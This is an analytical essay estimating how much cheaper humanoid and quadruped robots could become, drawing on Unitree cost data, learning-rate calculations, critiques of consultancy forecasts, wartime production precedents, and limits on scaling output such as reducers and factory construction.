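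These magnets are mainly useful for keeping production going. McKinsey notes that changes in China's export licensing have made supply volatile, and that Elon Musk has said magnet shortages affected production of Tesla's Optimus. A shortage can keep a company from finishing its robots even if magnets are a small share of the cost.

Iron nitride magnets would contain no rare earths, and they would be new to commercial motors. In theory, a compound of sixteen iron atoms and two nitrogen atoms could store about twice as much energy as the neodymium compound, and both ingredients are cheap. But the solid magnets that researchers have made from it are much weaker than this theoretical limit. They are also easier to demagnetize, which is a problem in a low-ratio robot joint, where large currents create strong opposing fields and the motor runs hot. In 2025, the American company Niron Magnetics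 started building a factory in Minnesota with a planned output of 1,500 tonnes a year. That would be enough for 375,000 humanoids at 4 kilograms each, but it is less than half a percent of China's 2025 output of neodymium magnets.

In 2024 the British company Materials Nexus announced that it had used machine learning to design a magnet without rare earths in three months. It said the ingredients cost a fifth as much as those of ordinary rare-earth magnets. Cheap ingredients alone would not make a magnet useful in robots, since robot makers have not adopted ferrite, which is already cheap. A new magnet would also have to be strong and resist demagnetization in a hot motor.

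A much stronger magnet could save more than a cheaper one. Doubling a magnet's maximum energy product would raise its field by about 41 percent, so a motor could produce the same torque with 29 percent less length, copper and steel. If those parts make up a quarter of an actuator's cost, the saving would be about 3.6 percent of the robot's bill. This assumes the motor's steel can carry the stronger field, but the steel often has to be thicker to do so.

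Even the candidate materials only now reaching factories were mostly discovered decades ago. Researchers made the first metallic glass in 1960 and reported iron nitride's unusual magnetism in 1972.

### Solid-state batteries

Ordinary lithium-ion cells contain a flammable liquid that carries lithium between the electrodes. An all-solid-state cell uses a solid instead, which can make it safer and allow electrodes that store more energy. XPeng, a Chinese car maker, announced in November 2025 that the new version of its Iron humanoid would use an all-solid-state battery. Such a battery counts as a new material for a robot because the cells had not been in ordinary commercial production.

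The main attraction of solid-state batteries is performance. Roland Berger reports that humanoids run for two to eight hours per charge and that the industry's target for 2028 is sixteen hours, ideally without a heavier battery. A denser cell would help. But XPeng's announcement is a maker's claim about a new product, and it doesn't show that the battery is cheaper. Solid-state cells from small pilot lines generally cost much more than ordinary cells, which car and electronics makers buy in large numbers.

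### What lower weight saves indirectly

The ceiling calculation leaves out the effects of reducing weight. A lighter limb needs less torque to move, so it can use a smaller motor. The smaller motor reduces the robot's weight further and uses less energy, so the battery can also be smaller. A lighter material could therefore lower the cost of parts that aren't made from it, including the actuators, which are the most expensive part of the robot.

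A hypothetical 40-kilogram humanoid shows how large the effect could be. It has a 10-kilogram aluminium frame, 16 kilograms of actuators, a 4-kilogram battery, and 10 kilograms of other parts. Its parts cost 60,000 yuan, including 30,000 for the actuators and 4,500 for the battery.

Suppose the maker switches to reinforced PEEK and reduces the frame's weight by 27 percent, or 2.7 kilograms. The robot now weighs 6.75 percent less. If the weight of the actuators and battery can fall in the same proportion, they lose 1.35 kilograms. That makes the robot lighter again, so they can lose about another 0.68 kilograms, then 0.34, and so on. Because actuators and battery make up half the robot's weight, each round saves half as much as the one before:

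total weight saved = 2.7 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 5.4 kilograms

The robot then weighs 34.6 kilograms, or 13.5 percent less. If the cost of the actuators and battery also falls by 13.5 percent, the maker saves about 4,700 yuan on them. The PEEK frame adds 2,200 yuan in material, which leaves a net saving of about 2,500 yuan, or 4 percent of the bill. With a magnesium frame, the robot would be slightly heavier, at 35.4 kilograms, but the maker would save about 4,000 yuan because magnesium costs no more than aluminium.

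These savings are optimistic, because an actuator's cost falls by a smaller percentage than its torque. An actuator that needs 13.5 percent less torque still needs a circuit board, sensors, bearings and assembly. The China Post Securities analysts estimate that the G1's large joints cost only one and a half times as much as its small ones, although the large joints are several times as strong. If that relationship holds, the lower torque would make each actuator about 5 percent cheaper.

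| New frame | Robot's weight | Net saving if actuator cost falls in proportion to torque | Net saving if actuator cost follows the G1 pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium alloy | 35.4 kg | 4,000 yuan (7%) | 1,800 yuan (3%) |
| Reinforced PEEK | 34.6 kg | 2,500 yuan (4%) | none |

The calculation leaves out the cost of shaping each frame, which could change the result in either direction. It also assumes that the robot carries nothing. If the robot must lift a 10-kilogram load, a PEEK frame reduces the torque its joints need by only 9 percent, because the load does not get lighter.

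The same method can estimate how much a maker could pay for a solid-state battery without raising the robot's total cost. If the new cells weighed half as much for the same energy, which is a generous assumption, the robot's weight would fall by about 9 percent, counting the smaller actuators and lower energy use. The maker could then pay up to 1.8 times as much per kilowatt-hour as for the old battery, or 1.35 times if actuator costs follow the G1 pattern. Above that price, the robot would still perform better but would cost more.

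The benefit of a lighter material also depends on where it removes weight. The effort needed to speed up a swinging leg depends on each part's weight multiplied by the square of its distance from the hip, so a kilogram 60 centimetres from the hip adds 36 times as much inertia as one at 10 centimetres. Lighter materials are therefore most useful in the feet, shins and hands, which make up only a small part of the frame. Designers already get much of the same benefit by moving motors closer to the body.

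A maker may also prefer to keep the same motors and use the lower weight to improve performance. Joints that need 13.5 percent less torque produce about 25 percent less heat in their windings. For a robot that overheats as easily as the early G1, running cooler could be worth more than a slightly cheaper motor.

The robot maker Unitree planned to spend about $153 million from its share sale on research into robot bodies, including lighter structural parts, more powerful motors and better cooling. It expects this work to improve performance and lower costs. But for frames, the cheapest way to reduce weight appears to be magnesium, which factories already know how to cast.

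## How much cheaper would further volume make robots?

Data on Unitree's quadrupeds allow a direct estimate of how much further volume could save. The company has sold tens of thousands of them, and its filings give sales and unit costs for four successive years. Applying the experience curve to these figures gives a learning rate.

### A learning rate from Unitree's quadrupeds

In 2022 Unitree sold 2,403 quadrupeds, which cost about 22,300 yuan each to make. By the end of 2025 its sales since the start of 2022 had reached 35,697, and the average cost for that year was 13,100 yuan. The calculation takes three steps:

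number of doublings = log₂(35,697 ÷ 2,403) = 3.9

cost ratio = 13,100 ÷ 22,300 = 0.587

learning rate = 1 − 0.587^(1 ÷ 3.9) = 13 percent

At that rate, halving the cost again would take about five more doublings, which means cumulative sales of about 1.2 million quadrupeds.

The estimated learning rate depends on when the count of cumulative sales begins. Unitree was already selling quadrupeds before 2022, and leaving out those sales makes the later growth look larger. If it had sold 3,000 of them by then (an illustrative figure), cumulative sales would have risen from 5,403 to 38,697. That is only 2.8 doublings, and the same fall in cost would imply a learning rate of 17 percent.

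The rate also varies widely from year to year.

| Period | Cumulative sales since the start of 2022 | Unit cost (yuan) | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 | 2,403 to 5,524 | 22,300 to 21,500 | 3% |
| 2023 to 2024 | 5,524 to 12,660 | 21,500 to 15,600 | 24% |
| 2024 to 2025 | 12,660 to 35,697 | 15,600 to 13,100 | 11% |

The jump in 2024 coincided with a shift in sales toward the small Go2, and a change in product mix can lower the average cost in a way that is easily mistaken for learning. Suppose Unitree made a small model for 10,000 yuan and an industrial one for 50,000, and neither cost changed. If the industrial model's share of sales dropped from 31 to 8 percent, the average cost would fall from 22,400 to 13,200 yuan, almost the same as the real fall. A shift toward industrial models would instead hide real savings. Unitree attributes most of its savings to changes in production,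 so mix is unlikely to account for the whole fall, but the true rate could be well above or below 13 percent.

The rate was lower for Unitree's humanoids. Between 2024 and 2025, their cumulative sales rose from 417 to 5,632, or 3.8 doublings, while unit cost fell by 23 percent. That is about 7 percent per doubling, even though smaller robots made up a growing share of sales.

One likely reason is that Unitree already had experience with the joints. By the end of 2025, it had put about 430,000 of them into quadrupeds sold since 2022 and about 130,000 into humanoids. If the company raised its cumulative humanoid output tenfold and built no more quadrupeds, its total number of joints would only triple. Forecasts that start from the small number of humanoids built so far therefore overstate how much experience their makers have left to gain.

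### What forecasters assume

*How quickly could robots scale up?* (Todd 2025), a widely discussed forecast, uses an experience curve. Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on risks from AI, and wrote the post in a personal capacity. He doesn't sell robots, but their rapid spread would strengthen the case for the charity's work. He starts with a humanoid that costs $100,000 and a world output of 10,000 a year. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, and if each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the cost falls to about $10,000.

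Todd also considers an output of one billion robots a year. That is 100,000 times the starting level, or 16.6 doublings. If each doubling cut the cost by 20 percent, the total reduction would be 97.5 percent, bringing the cost to about $2,500. He counts annual rather than cumulative output, which makes little difference while output grows at a steady rate.

The choice of 20 percent matters far more. Todd takes it from solar panels and notes that estimates for other industries range from 5 to 40 percent. After 16.6 doublings, the robot would cost about $43,000 at a 5 percent rate, about $10,000 at the 13 percent estimated from Unitree's quadrupeds, and $21 at 40 percent.

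The consultancy Bain expects a humanoid's bill of materials to fall from $40,000–50,000 to $10,000–20,000 by 2035 (Qian, 2025, *Humanoid Robots' Production Costs to Drop 70% Over Next Decade, Report Says*). Bain bases this partly on electric and plug-in cars, whose bills of materials fell by 50 to 60 percent in a decade. The comparison is imperfect, because much of the saving on those cars came from the battery, which is a small part of a robot's cost.

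Bain also expects planetary roller screws and six-axis force sensors to become 70 to 80 percent cheaper as more companies make them. It puts these parts at about 40 percent of a humanoid's production cost, so the total would fall by about 30 percent. To reach Bain's overall saving of 60 to 70 percent, everything else in the robot would have to become roughly 50 to 70 percent cheaper. Yet Bain expects chips, batteries and cooling systems to take five to ten years to improve substantially.

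We can calculate the learning rates that these consultancy forecasts imply but don't state. For the table, we assume that makers worldwide had built 20,000 humanoids by the end of 2025, including 15,000 that year, and that annual output then grows by the same percentage each year. Bain forecasts sales of 6 million humanoids in 2035. Roland Berger doesn't give a starting cost for its entry-level robot, so we use the two cost estimates for the parts of a Unitree G1, which is about the same size. Roland Berger's component figures correspond to sales of about 30 million humanoids in 2035, half of them entry-level.

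| Forecast | Change in cost | Doublings | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, whole robot | $100,000 to $10,000 | 10 | 20% (assumed) |
| Bain, parts by 2035 | $45,000 to $15,000 (midpoints) | 9.4 | 11% |
| Roland Berger, entry-level parts by 2035 | $6,100–9,000 to $3,900 | 11.5 | 4–7% |

Even if there were twice as many robots as the assumed 20,000, these results would change only slightly, because that would remove just one doubling. The two consultancies therefore expect slower learning than Todd does, and Bain's rate is close to the one for Unitree's quadrupeds. Both firms sell advice to companies deciding whether to enter the industry, so they benefit if the market looks large. That gives them more reason to exaggerate sales than to understate learning.

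The think tank RethinkX, which forecasts technological disruption, is more optimistic. It expects robots to cost far less than $10,000 once robots build all the robots, mine the materials and generate the energy. Automating final assembly alone would save little, because China Post Securities estimates that assembly accounts for only 3,000 of the 44,600 yuan it costs to produce a basic G1. Most of the labour is in the factories that make the parts, so the saving RethinkX expects requires automation throughout the supply chain.

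### How the forecasts compare with 2026 prices

Older forecasts of robot costs have mostly been too high. In February 2024 the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that a humanoid cost $30,000 to $150,000 to make, 40 percent less than a year earlier. It had expected costs to fall by 15 to 20 percent a year. At the forecast pace, the low end would have fallen to about $20,000 by early 2026, but by then a basic G1 cost an estimated $6,600 to produce.

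In 2025 Morgan Stanley estimated that a humanoid cost $200,000 in high-income countries, and predicted that the cost would fall to $150,000 by 2028 and $50,000 by 2050. Evidently neither bank predicted costs that were too low, even though both earn money from trading and share sales, and a promising new industry brings them business.

Full-size robots are a fairer test than the child-sized G1. UBTECH's Walker S3 starts at 180,000 yuan, or about $23,400 without value-added tax. If UBTECH earns its 2025 company-wide gross margin of 37.7 percent on the robot, the S3 costs about $14,600 to make. Only a year earlier, Bain forecast that the parts of a humanoid would cost $10,000 to $20,000 in 2035. The S3's margin may be much thinner than the company average, but even at 15 percent the robot would cost just under $20,000 to make.

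The forecasters' starting figures were too high for the robots that Chinese companies actually sell, so prices below their forecasts don't mean that costs fell along a steeper curve than they expected. Todd began at $100,000 in January 2025, when Unitree's average humanoid already cost about $12,000 to make. Bain's starting bill includes expensive roller screws and force sensors, but Unitree had avoided much of that hardware by using low-ratio planetary joints. A company can save that money only once, so projecting the gap between old forecasts and current prices into the future would be a mistake.

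### Does volume cause costs to fall?

A learning rate is useful to a government or company planning a large order only if the extra volume itself lowers costs. An ordinary experience curve can't show whether it does, because lower prices also raise sales, and because output usually grows steadily over time.

*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) examines American military production in the Second World War. This is an unusually good test of whether higher volume lowers costs, because orders depended mainly on battlefield needs rather than on price. Orders also rose sharply and then fell, which broke the usual link between output and time. Ford, for example, was building 400 M-20 armoured cars a month by September 1943 and far fewer the next spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling even as monthly output dropped, so experience seems to have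 mattered more than the current rate of production.

The team added a time trend to the experience curve:

C = C₁ × X^(−b) × e^(−at)

Here C is unit cost, X is cumulative output and t is time. The exponent b measures the effect of experience, while a measures improvement from sources other than a product's own output, such as better machine tools or ideas from other industries. They estimated both from three sets of records. The learning rates below are converted from their values of b.

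| Wartime records | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the cost fall due to the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 military products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, seven branches of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and the time trend contributed about equally. Volume did cause savings, but a simple experience curve overstates them, especially in the two datasets that measure costs or prices rather than labour.

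The evidence is weaker for contract prices than for the other two sets. The effect of experience on those prices falls just short of statistical significance when a time trend is included, and it disappears if each branch has its own trend. The results also depend on how much of each product manufacturers had made before the war, which the team often had to estimate. The trend's share could be as high as 70 percent under plausible alternative estimates. However, the government renegotiated prices to match actual costs, which gave most contractors little direct incentive to save money, so competing robot makers might learn faster.

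Labour hours can also fall because workers have better machines. Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships that American yards built in large numbers during the war, were long a textbook case of workers learning through practice. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used National Archives records of the yards' investment in equipment and of the ships' quality. The estimated rate of learning changed markedly once he included the investment. According to Lafond and colleagues, his results suggest that extra equipment accounted for most of the productivity gain.

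Thompson also found that part of the yards' gain came from building worse ships. The same could happen with robots. Roland Berger reports that advanced robotic hands currently last less than a year in volume use. A hand that cost 20 percent less but wore out twice as fast would cost more per year of use, even though its unit cost had fallen.

Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, examined how individual aircraft plants responded to orders. The military tended to give orders to plants it expected to deliver quickly, so a simple comparison would confuse the effect of orders with their cause. He therefore predicted demand at each plant from the output of all the other plants making the same broad type of aircraft. A change in strategy that called for more bombers, for instance, raised demand at every bomber plant, efficient or not. He found that each additional 1 percent of demand raised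 productivity by about a third of a percent.

The gains were 60 to 100 percent larger in plants that had already been running near full capacity. These plants switched from building aircraft almost by hand to using production lines, and they gave more work to subcontractors. A large robot order may therefore reduce costs more if suppliers have to reorganise to meet it than if they can meet it with idle machines. The cost of expanding capacity could offset some of that saving.

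We can use these findings to adjust the estimate for Unitree's quadrupeds. If half of their cost fall since 2022 would have happened without the company's own growth, the learning rate is about 7 percent per doubling of cumulative output, and costs also fall by about 8.5 percent a year regardless of Unitree's output. A buyer whose orders suddenly raised cumulative output tenfold would then cut unit cost by about 20 percent, rather than the 36 percent that the simple curve predicts. Doubling cumulative output would reduce unit cost slightly less than waiting a year.

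That trend could change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that AI capable of replacing human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Better motor designs and factory methods could then lower robot costs much faster than in the past, even if robot output grew slowly.

### Why common parts gain less from robot volume

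Doubling robot output doubles manufacturing experience only for parts made mainly for robots. If each humanoid carries a one-kilowatt-hour battery, which is generous for a small one, raising world output from 50,000 to 100,000 humanoids a year would require another 50,000 kilowatt-hours of cells. The world already makes more than a billion kilowatt-hours of lithium-ion cells a year, so the increase would be about 0.005 percent. At 4 kilograms per robot, the additional robots would need 200 tonnes of magnets, compared with China's 2025 output of about 330,000 tonnes.

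The wartime records contain a similar case in the army's Quartermaster branch, which bought clothing and other common goods that American factories had long made in large quantities. Its contract prices rose during the war, while those of the other branches fell. Lafond and colleagues left the branch out of their main estimate because it was so different.

Because of these common parts, a robot's overall learning rate should fall as output grows. In the China Post Securities estimate for a basic G1, for example, the joints cost 27,500 yuan and the other parts 14,100. If the joints became 20 percent cheaper with each doubling of output and the other parts stayed the same price, the first doubling would cut the total cost by 13 percent, the same as the rate measured for Unitree's quadrupeds. The tenth doubling would cut it by only 4 percent, because the other parts would by then make up a larger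 share of the total.

| Cumulative output | Cost if all parts fall 13% per doubling (yuan) | Cost if only the joints fall, by 20% (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Current level | 41,600 | 41,600 |
| 10 times | 26,400 | 27,200 |
| 100 times | 16,800 | 20,300 |
| 1,000 times | 10,700 | 17,100 |

Up to about ten times current output, the two versions give almost the same cost. After a thousandfold increase, the version with a constant learning rate gives a cost more than a third lower than the other. Four years of Unitree data can't show which version is more accurate.

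Both versions are simplified. The joints contain bearings, copper and magnets that other industries already buy in bulk, so 20 percent may be too optimistic for the joints. The prices of the remaining parts will also change. Lidars may get cheaper as car makers buy more of them, while memory chips became more expensive in 2026 because of demand unrelated to robots.

### The cost of the raw materials

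However many robots a company builds, it still has to pay for the material in them. A rough calculation for a 35-kilogram humanoid the size of a G1 gives the lowest cost that robots could approach as production volume grows. The material weights are illustrative. The aluminium and magnet prices follow from figures given earlier, and the other prices are round numbers. The magnet price covers only the rare earths, while the battery price is for finished cells.

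| Material | Weight (kg) | Price per kg (yuan) | Cost (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 15 | 22 | 330 |
| Steel | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Plastics | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| Copper | 3 | 100 | 300 |
| Battery cells | 3 | 80 | 240 |
| Magnets | 2 | 225 | 450 |
| Total | 35 | | 1,420 |

The total is about $210, or 3 percent of the estimated cost of a G1's parts. It leaves out the computer chips, which are expensive but weigh almost nothing. Doubling every price in the table would raise the total to only 7 percent of the parts cost, so raw materials are far from limiting the price of today's robots.

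The floor is more useful for checking long-range forecasts. Unitree's average humanoid cost 61,300 yuan to make in 2025, and Todd's 97.5 percent fall would bring that down to about 1,500 yuan. That would barely cover the materials, leaving almost nothing for machining, electronics or assembly, so a 20 percent learning rate can't continue for 16.6 doublings from Unitree's present costs.

In his own weight comparison, Todd estimates that a humanoid contains about a tenth of the material in a car that costs around $10,000 to make, so it might eventually cost $1,000. He doubles this to $2,000 in case the parts for fine movement remain difficult to make. At the prices in the table, the materials for an 80-kilogram robot would cost about $480, so his two estimates are only two to four times the material cost.

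Current robots are priced much further above the cost of their materials. A basic Go2 weighs 15 kilograms and sells for just under 10,000 yuan. That is about 670 yuan per kilogram, more than 16 times the average material cost in the table. Although Unitree has sold tens of thousands of quadrupeds, most of the price still pays for work done on the materials, along with chips, tax and profit. At the Go2's price per kilogram, a 35-kilogram humanoid would sell for about 23,000 yuan, less than a quarter of the G1's launch price.

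Magnets and copper make up more than half of the material cost in the table, but only about 2 percent of the G1's parts bill today. If a thousandfold increase in output cut that bill to 17,100 yuan, they would still account for only about 4 percent.

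## How fast could robot production grow, and what would hold it back?

Robot output would take five years to grow a thousandfold (about ten doublings) if it doubled every six months, and thirty years if it doubled every three years. How soon higher volume lowers robot costs therefore depends on how fast factories and their suppliers can expand.

### Capacity, output and sales

A factory's capacity is the number of robots it could build in a year, its output is the number it builds, and its sales are the number customers have bought. Capacity can be a poor guide to output. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, reports that the American company Agility Robotics builds 150 to 500 humanoids a year at its RoboFab plant, against a target of 10,000.

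The largest Chinese makers are much closer to full production. The market research firm IDC (2026) projected that several would be able to build tens of thousands of robots a year by 2026. AgiBot announced its 10,000th robot in March 2026 and reached 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is a pace of roughly 20,000 a year. AgiBot shipped about 19,500 humanoids from the start of 2025 to the end of September 2026, so it can't have built up a large stock of unsold robots.

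Shipments can also differ from sales. Unitree announced that it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Annual Champion Changes Hands?*, but its prospectus records 5,215 sold. The rest may have been in transit at the end of the year.

| Humanoids shipped | 2025 | January to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 5,168 | 9,700 | about 4,600 |
| Unitree | more than 5,500 | more than 7,000 | about 4,200 |
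| UBTECH | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 3,200 |
| World | 13,000 to 16,000 | more than 22,000 | more than 16,000 |

The lower world total for 2025 and that year's figures for AgiBot and UBTECH come from the research firm Omdia, as reported in TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). The higher total comes from Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, and the first-half figures come from its *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026). For the third quarter, we multiplied the world total in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) by the market shares in Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026).

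TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives another count for the first half of 2026, about 19,100. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) cites an IDC figure of nearly 25,000. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports a Chinese industry committee's count of more than 40,000 for China alone. That count is hard to believe if it covers the same kinds of robot as the others. AgiBot and Unitree shipped about 17,000 between them, so smaller Chinese makers would have had to ship another 23,000, yet Galbot, the third-largest maker in Counterpoint's count, shipped about 1,100.

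By the end of September, the 2026 total had passed 38,000 humanoids. If the last quarter only matches the third, the year will end at about 54,000, more than three times the 2025 figure. To reach IDC's forecast of 510,000 in 2030, the annual total would then have to double about every 15 months, less than half the current pace.

Denain and Rivière estimate that makers worldwide built about 81,000 quadrupeds in 2025. They also put Unitree's market share at about 40 percent, but the 23,037 quadrupeds in the company's accounts would be only 28 percent of 81,000. If the 40 percent refers to units sold in 2025, the true total was closer to 58,000. No public count for 2026 appears to exist. If production followed the study's growth trend, it would reach about 186,000 this year.

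### What happens when demand jumps?

Denain and Rivière asked how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assumed that money would not limit the expansion and that ordinary human managers and workers would run it. They started from the growth of five types of robot from 2022 to 2025.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
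| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The study gives little weight to the humanoid trend because that trend began from a few hundred robots and most buyers wanted them for research or publicity. If current trends continue, it projects 75 million humanoids, 24 million quadrupeds, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots a year in 2031. Most of these figures don't match the doubling times in the table, which would give about 12 million quadrupeds, 73 million drones and 108 million wheeled robots after six years.

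The study's historical comparisons are more useful. Denain and Rivière looked for cases where a sudden need forced manufacturers to expand, and compared yearly growth before and after. A multiplier of 2 means output doubled each year.

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 times |
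| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 times |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 times |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 times |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 times |

The study uses a multiplier of 1.4 to 2.2, its range for the most comparable cases. Quadruped output already grows about 2.3-fold a year, so applying the multiplier gives annual growth of 3.2- to 5.1-fold, or a doubling every five to seven months (the study's figure is five to eight). Output of drones, wheeled robots and arms would double every 10 to 16 months.

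It is uncertain whether robot production would follow these precedents. Wartime governments could order car factories to build tanks, and robot makers have no such power. But the market for a machine that replaces manual workers would be far larger than the market for tanks, and it would not disappear when a war ended.

New factories take time to build, even when demand grows quickly. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière expect an urgently built robot factory in China to take six to nine months. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more, though converting a car plant can take six to ten months. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet of factory floor, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

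That floor area assumes that RoboFab reaches 60 percent of its production target, more than twelve times what it builds now. Car factories already produce about as many vehicles per square foot as this assumes for robots, and a car is much larger than a humanoid, so the assumption is less risky than it sounds.

The study then combines the precedents with the time needed for factories and parts. It assumes that demand jumps at the end of 2027 and estimates the annual production rate three years later.

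| Yearly output at the end of 2030 | From historical growth rates | Clearly achievable with factories and parts | Plausible | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 10–30 million | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 15–60 million | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 150–600 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Estimates of humanoid production are lower when they account for the need for factories and parts, because companies would spend much of 2028 building plants. Even the low estimate of 1.5 million humanoids is nearly thirty times the likely total for 2026.

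### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine expanded drone production without waiting for large factories. Its army uses first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, mostly as guided weapons. Ukrainian makers started in small workshops and grew to produce more than 2 million FPV drones a year, according to Denain and Rivière. Ukraine's defence ministry bought over 1.5 million drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025.

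The makers could grow this fast because hobbyists and camera operators had already created a market for the parts. An FPV drone consists mainly of a frame, four motors with propellers, a battery, a camera, a radio and a control board, which workers can assemble on a bench. The historical table shows a much smaller acceleration, but that figure is for world output, so it probably hides much of the growth in Ukraine.

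Building two million drones a year, with four motors each, takes 8 million motors. A quadruped has twelve, so the same number of motors would equip about 670,000 quadrupeds, eight times the 2025 output. But a drone motor turns its propeller directly, while a robot's joint also needs gears that survive millions of steps. Production of quadrupeds with simple low-ratio joints could come closer to matching the growth of Ukraine's drone production than production of humanoids with many precision screws and reducers.

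### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière leave out the possibility that robots will help make more robots. *The Industrial Explosion*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, starts from that possibility. It describes three stages of growth that would follow once AI could do all the mental work in the economy.

In the first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI directs them. A novice with a headset and an expert system could work almost as well as an expert. *The Industrial Explosion* multiplies a doubling of output per worker, a tripling from better-run organisations and a doubling of the number of workers to get a twelvefold increase, which it rounds to tenfold within a few years. This stage needs no new robots or materials.

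In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that robots and the factories that make them could then double about once a year with current physical technology. The argument depends on AI being able to control a robot as well as a person controls their body. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot.

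One way to derive the yearly figure is from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Forethought's podcast *How fast is post-AGI growth?* describes a calculation of how fast an economy could copy itself if labour were free. It also gives a doubling time of roughly a year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the logic. Suppose that the robots, factories, mines and power stations in such an economy are worth $100 billion. In a year they produce $80 billion of new equipment, after using up materials and parts, while $10 billion of the old equipment wears out. Then

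growth rate = (80 − 10) ÷ 100 = 70 percent a year

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ growth rate = 0.69 ÷ 0.70 = about one year

Real economies grow much more slowly because people consume most of what they produce, and because new machines are of little use without workers to run them. Free robot labour would remove the need for human workers, and the calculation assumes that all output is reinvested and that new equipment starts work at once. If each new plant took nine months to build, the doubling time in the example would rise to about a year and a half.

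A robot as capable as a person, working 20 hours a day, could do all the work of producing a basic G1 in about two and a half months. The G1 costs an estimated 44,600 yuan to produce, which would cover about 1,500 hours of work even if all of it went on wages at 30 yuan an hour. Mines, steelworks and power stations take longer to produce output worth as much as the equipment that went into them, so the estimate for the whole economy is slower.

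Most of the published criticism comes from readers who think the estimate is too cautious. One commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* says the paper underrates superintelligent AI, which might engineer organisms that build factories. The paper suggests, by analogy with living things, that doubling times might eventually fall to days or weeks, but the same commenter doubts that evolution found the fastest possible method. A commenter on *Once robots can do physical jobs* expects production to reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence, based partly on the observation that SpaceX moves about five times as fast as rival rocket company Blue Origin. Neither commenter explains where the reducers or the electricity would come from, so their estimates are weaker than the one they criticise.

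A more serious difficulty is that the yearly figure applies to an economy in which robots already do the work. Reaching that point involves the factory delays and part shortages that Denain and Rivière describe. But robot output could at first grow faster than the yearly figure, as American tank output did, because robot makers can take over car plants and buy parts that other industries already produce. That advantage ends when robots use a large share of the world's steel, motors and power, after which all those industries have to grow together.

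In the third stage, microscopic machines would assemble products from very small parts. Nobody yet knows how to build these machines, so this is the only stage that depends on a discovery.

### Reducers, screws and grinding machines

Denain and Rivière calculated how many robots the current world supply of each part could equip if robot makers bought all of it. Other industries need the same parts, so the practical limits are lower.

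| Part | Humanoids a year | Quadrupeds a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers, which use a rolling off-centre disc | 500,000 | – |
| Harmonic reducers | 1 million | 1.5 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | – |
| Motors with position control | 4.5 million | 10 million |

Reducers would run short first, while there would be enough cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring even at a hundred times current robot output. If humanoid output keeps doubling about every seven months, it will reach 500,000 a year in 2028. On IDC's slower forecast, it will barely reach that level in 2030.

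The ceiling for quadrupeds could be too high, because it implies about four planetary reducers per robot and Unitree's quadrupeds have twelve driven joints. But it could instead be too low, because ordinary machine shops can make the low-ratio gears used in these quadrupeds and in small humanoids such as the G1. More dexterous hands would make the reducer shortage worse. Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators per hand, and if other makers copied it, each robot could need three times as many reducers.

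Making more precision reducers and screws requires more grinding machines. Leaderdrive reports a one- to two-year wait for imported thread grinders, which is longer than it takes to build a factory in China. Machine tools could therefore limit the first two years of a rapid expansion more than buildings would, though buying Chinese grinders shortens the wait.

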